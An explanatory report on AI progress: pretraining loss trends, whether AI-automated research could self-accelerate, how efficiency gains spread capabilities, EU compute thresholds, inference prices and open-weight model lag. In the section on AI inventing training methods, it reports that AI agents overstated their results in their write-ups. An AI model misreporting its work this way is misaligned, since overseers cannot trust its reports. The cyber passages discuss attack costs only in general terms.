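The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might partly be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz relays this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but doubts that it is right. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. It may also not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so failing to correct for the change could make progress after GPT-4 look flatter than it was and exaggerate the later break. The tokenizer change would not explain a steep fall among the 2026 models if they all use the same tokenizer.

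Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR said that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The difference before 2026 supports gw's explanation for part of OpenAI's break. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, so if Anthropic's speed-up is real, something else contributed to it, whether AI-assisted research, larger training runs or both.

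Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss does. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance when reasoning at length before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes, and they suggested that OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens to different degrees over time. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis is consistent with Kaplan's observation, also reported by Techkoll, that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities with almost no change in loss. The loss records are therefore evidence of faster progress in pretraining, but not of a matching acceleration in capability.

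### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could speed up research for a while without the process feeding on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examined the stronger possibility, that AI progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over the research, even with hardware fixed. In many models of this process the outcome depends on one number:

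r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each doubling of research inputs brings r doublings of efficiency. If AI does all the research, and twice the efficiency means twice the research effort from the same chips, then each doubling of efficiency leads to r more. Successive doublings come faster if r is greater than 1, while diminishing returns slow progress if r is less than 1.

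The estimate of r depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which is disputed. If research inputs double every year, an efficiency gain of 3x a year makes r log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. The gain of 1.6x to 2x a year seen in the NanoGPT speedrun, where the scale is fixed, would make r 0.7 to 1.

Ho and others have objected that scale dependence inflates r. Davidson illustrated the objection with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which might be only 1.1x more efficient than ordinary ones at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4x at 10²⁵. If developers find the technique while their training runs are small and then scale up a thousandfold, they will record a gain of 4x. If software alone drove the acceleration, compute would barely grow and they would gain much less.

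Davidson accepted the objection but argued that the correction is small if companies measure progress over short periods. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, the usual calculation gives a gain of about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company would use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed scale is 2.5x.

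On a logarithmic scale, this correction lowers the rate of progress, and so r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.6 would become 1.2, which is still enough to sustain the feedback, but an r of 1.2 would become 0.9, which is not. The argument also applies only to measurements made within one company over about a year, and Davidson was guessing that companies measure this way. Scale dependence could have a much larger effect on public estimates that compare today's models with those of a decade ago.

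Fixed compute could also slow the search for new techniques. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson split the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson more confident, mostly in the first link. Extra labour had apparently doubled the pace without hitting a compute shortage, so Davidson ruled out the strictest bottleneck claims, but not the more plausible view that a shortage would start to matter later.

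### Can AI invent a training method?

The full feedback loop requires AI systems that can find new methods without human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarises an Epoch AI experiment that tested this ability. The researchers chose a recent human invention that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked AI agents to discover their own technique that would improve training as much.

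The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models already knew of the human method and did better, but did not fully solve the task.

These results are consistent with METR's assessment. AI can greatly speed up a research team by writing code and running experiments while people decide which ideas to test, and Cotra's 10x refers to researchers working with AI. But the calculation with r assumes that people are no longer needed, and the agents in this experiment fell well short of replacing them. However, the experiment measured the agents against a single invention, and AI companies can give their own agents stronger models and far more compute.

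## Whether efficiency gains make capable models cheap and widely available

Efficiency gains lower the cost of reproducing existing capabilities and help developers reach new ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Under the access effect, training a model to a given level costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys a better model each year, which also benefits the actors with the largest budgets.

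Their model includes hardware as well as algorithms:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into FLOP, f_a converts FLOP into performance, and p is the resulting performance. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years if efficiency improves 3x a year, or after two years if it improves 10x a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years, which would cut the price of each FLOP to roughly a quarter over four years. In the 3x case, the cost of training would then fall about 400-fold in four years, so a training run that costs $200 million today would cost about $500,000.

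After those four years, a developer that still trains with 10²⁶ FLOP gets results that would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. It keeps its hundredfold lead over the newcomer with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lead grows if it buys more compute. Pilz and colleagues noted that the largest investors have raised their spending much faster than everyone else. Smaller actors catch up fully only on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s.

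The example also assumes that efficiency improves as much for small training runs as for large ones. If part of the yearly gain comes from innovations that help more at larger scales, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP benefits less, and access to capable models spreads more slowly.

### Compute thresholds in law

The access effect erodes compute thresholds such as the one in the EU's AI Act. *Article 51* of the Act, now in force, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The capability in the example initially takes ten times that much compute to train. The compute required would fall below the threshold after about two years if efficiency improves 3x a year, or after one year at 10x.

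Existing models with nearly equal measured capability already fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and is above the threshold, with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released three months later scores 142.2 but is below the threshold, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original GPT-4 is also above the threshold, although it scores only 126.

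Growth in training compute has the opposite effect, because it pushes more models over the regulatory threshold whether or not they are near the frontier. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

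The law provides for these changes. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements" as one possible reason. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. That doesn't depend on compute, but it requires someone to evaluate the model first, whereas a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance.

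### How quickly other developers catch up

How quickly efficiency gains widen access to capable models depends on catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025) estimates this fall directly. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher fitted a line to the logarithm of compute for the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

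Besides the median of 16x a year, Scher calculated an average of about 60x that gave more weight to levels with more data. After also considering other research, Scher guessed that the next year's rate would be 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

The interval is wide because each line is fitted to at most eight models. The line for a score of 10 is fitted to only three, and its rate ranged from about 1.2x to 10,000,000x a year depending on which frontier models Scher left out. The method also selects the lowest compute figures, so an underestimate for one model can determine the trend. Such errors raised an early version of the result to 200x.

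As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, an inefficient first model can distort the result. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell from 57x to 44x but the median stayed at 16x. The median is therefore the safer figure, although both the average and the median treat models that use more computation when answering as if they simply needed less compute to train.

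Distillation is one reason catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model can learn solutions that the stronger one found only through long reinforcement learning. If the developer also has the stronger model's weights, it can train the smaller model on the probability the stronger one assigns to every possible next token, which contains more information than the chosen token alone.

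However, the smaller model's compute figure leaves out the training of the stronger one. If the stronger model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller one 10²⁴, producing the first small model took slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Each further model distilled from the stronger one takes another 10²⁴. Distillation therefore makes a capability cheap to reproduce only after someone has paid to train the stronger model. The leading developers can also make distillation harder by restricting who may use their models.

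### The price of using a model

A developer pays to train a model once, but pays to run it for every answer. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year over the past five years. They looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold drop.

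These are prices for running models, and they can fall without any improvement in training. The cost of an answer is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, which depends on the size of the model, the hardware and the seller's profit margin. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall by a factor of 75 a year when a capability is new, but by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. They suggested that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology drive the price down. A reader, Nils Lehr, added that investors may be subsidising prices, since AI companies are making losses.

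For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell about 3x a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. If hardware contributes another 1.4x a year, the two multiply to about 4x of the 13x. Margins, competition and differences between the samples could then account for the remaining factor of roughly three.

Developers can also use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model on much more text than would be efficient for training alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that developers were training recent models on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 scaling law recommends.

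A model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. Scher compared two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the benchmarks, which raised the estimated cost of running them from $3.40 to $38.

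### How far open-weight models are behind

Most people who want a capable model can use an open-weight one instead of training their own, and pay only to run it. Their access therefore depends on how far open-weight releases lag behind the frontier. In the newest comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

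Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 analysis. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. These estimates use different tests and models, but none is evidence that open-weight models are about to catch up. Together, the access and performance effects would produce a lag that stays at several months, because followers reach each level after the leaders have moved on.

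The lag between open-weight models and the best closed models may have narrowed in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag near the top of the newer range. Defenders can use this time to prepare with the help of the better closed models. Once comparable open-weight models are released, anyone can remove their safeguards, and their developers can't withdraw the copies.

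Developers can also keep improving open-weight models without better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to their release dates and the loss of the underlying pretrained models. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

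This helps developers with little money, who can download a pretrained model and pay only for the later training. The 52% is not a pure efficiency gain, though, because the fit doesn't account for the compute used in post-training or to generate answers, and both may have grown. Some of the improvement may also have come from distilling stronger models. Ivanov was testing the proposal to limit pretraining loss and was unsure whether the result would apply to closed models.

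### What still limits access

Developers can only use the methods they know about. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argued that methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Open weights only partly solve this, because users can adapt the finished model but would struggle to train its successor without full details of how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

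The cost of running a model is a weaker barrier, at least for a single valuable task. In AISI's tests, an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack used up to 100 million tokens. At list prices, that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. These costs add up for a company running thousands of tasks a day, but they would hardly stop a determined attacker.

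Hardware is a larger obstacle for people who want to run the best open models themselves. A mixture-of-experts design saves computation but not memory, because the computer still has to hold all the parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes about a terabyte, so twelve data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each can't quite hold it. Ivanov had to leave DeepSeek V4 Pro out of the analysis because it didn't fit on the available machine.

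Users can avoid this cost by paying a hosting company per token, or by waiting for smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. People who needed to keep a model on their own computer therefore waited longer than those who could rent a server, but only by a matter of months.
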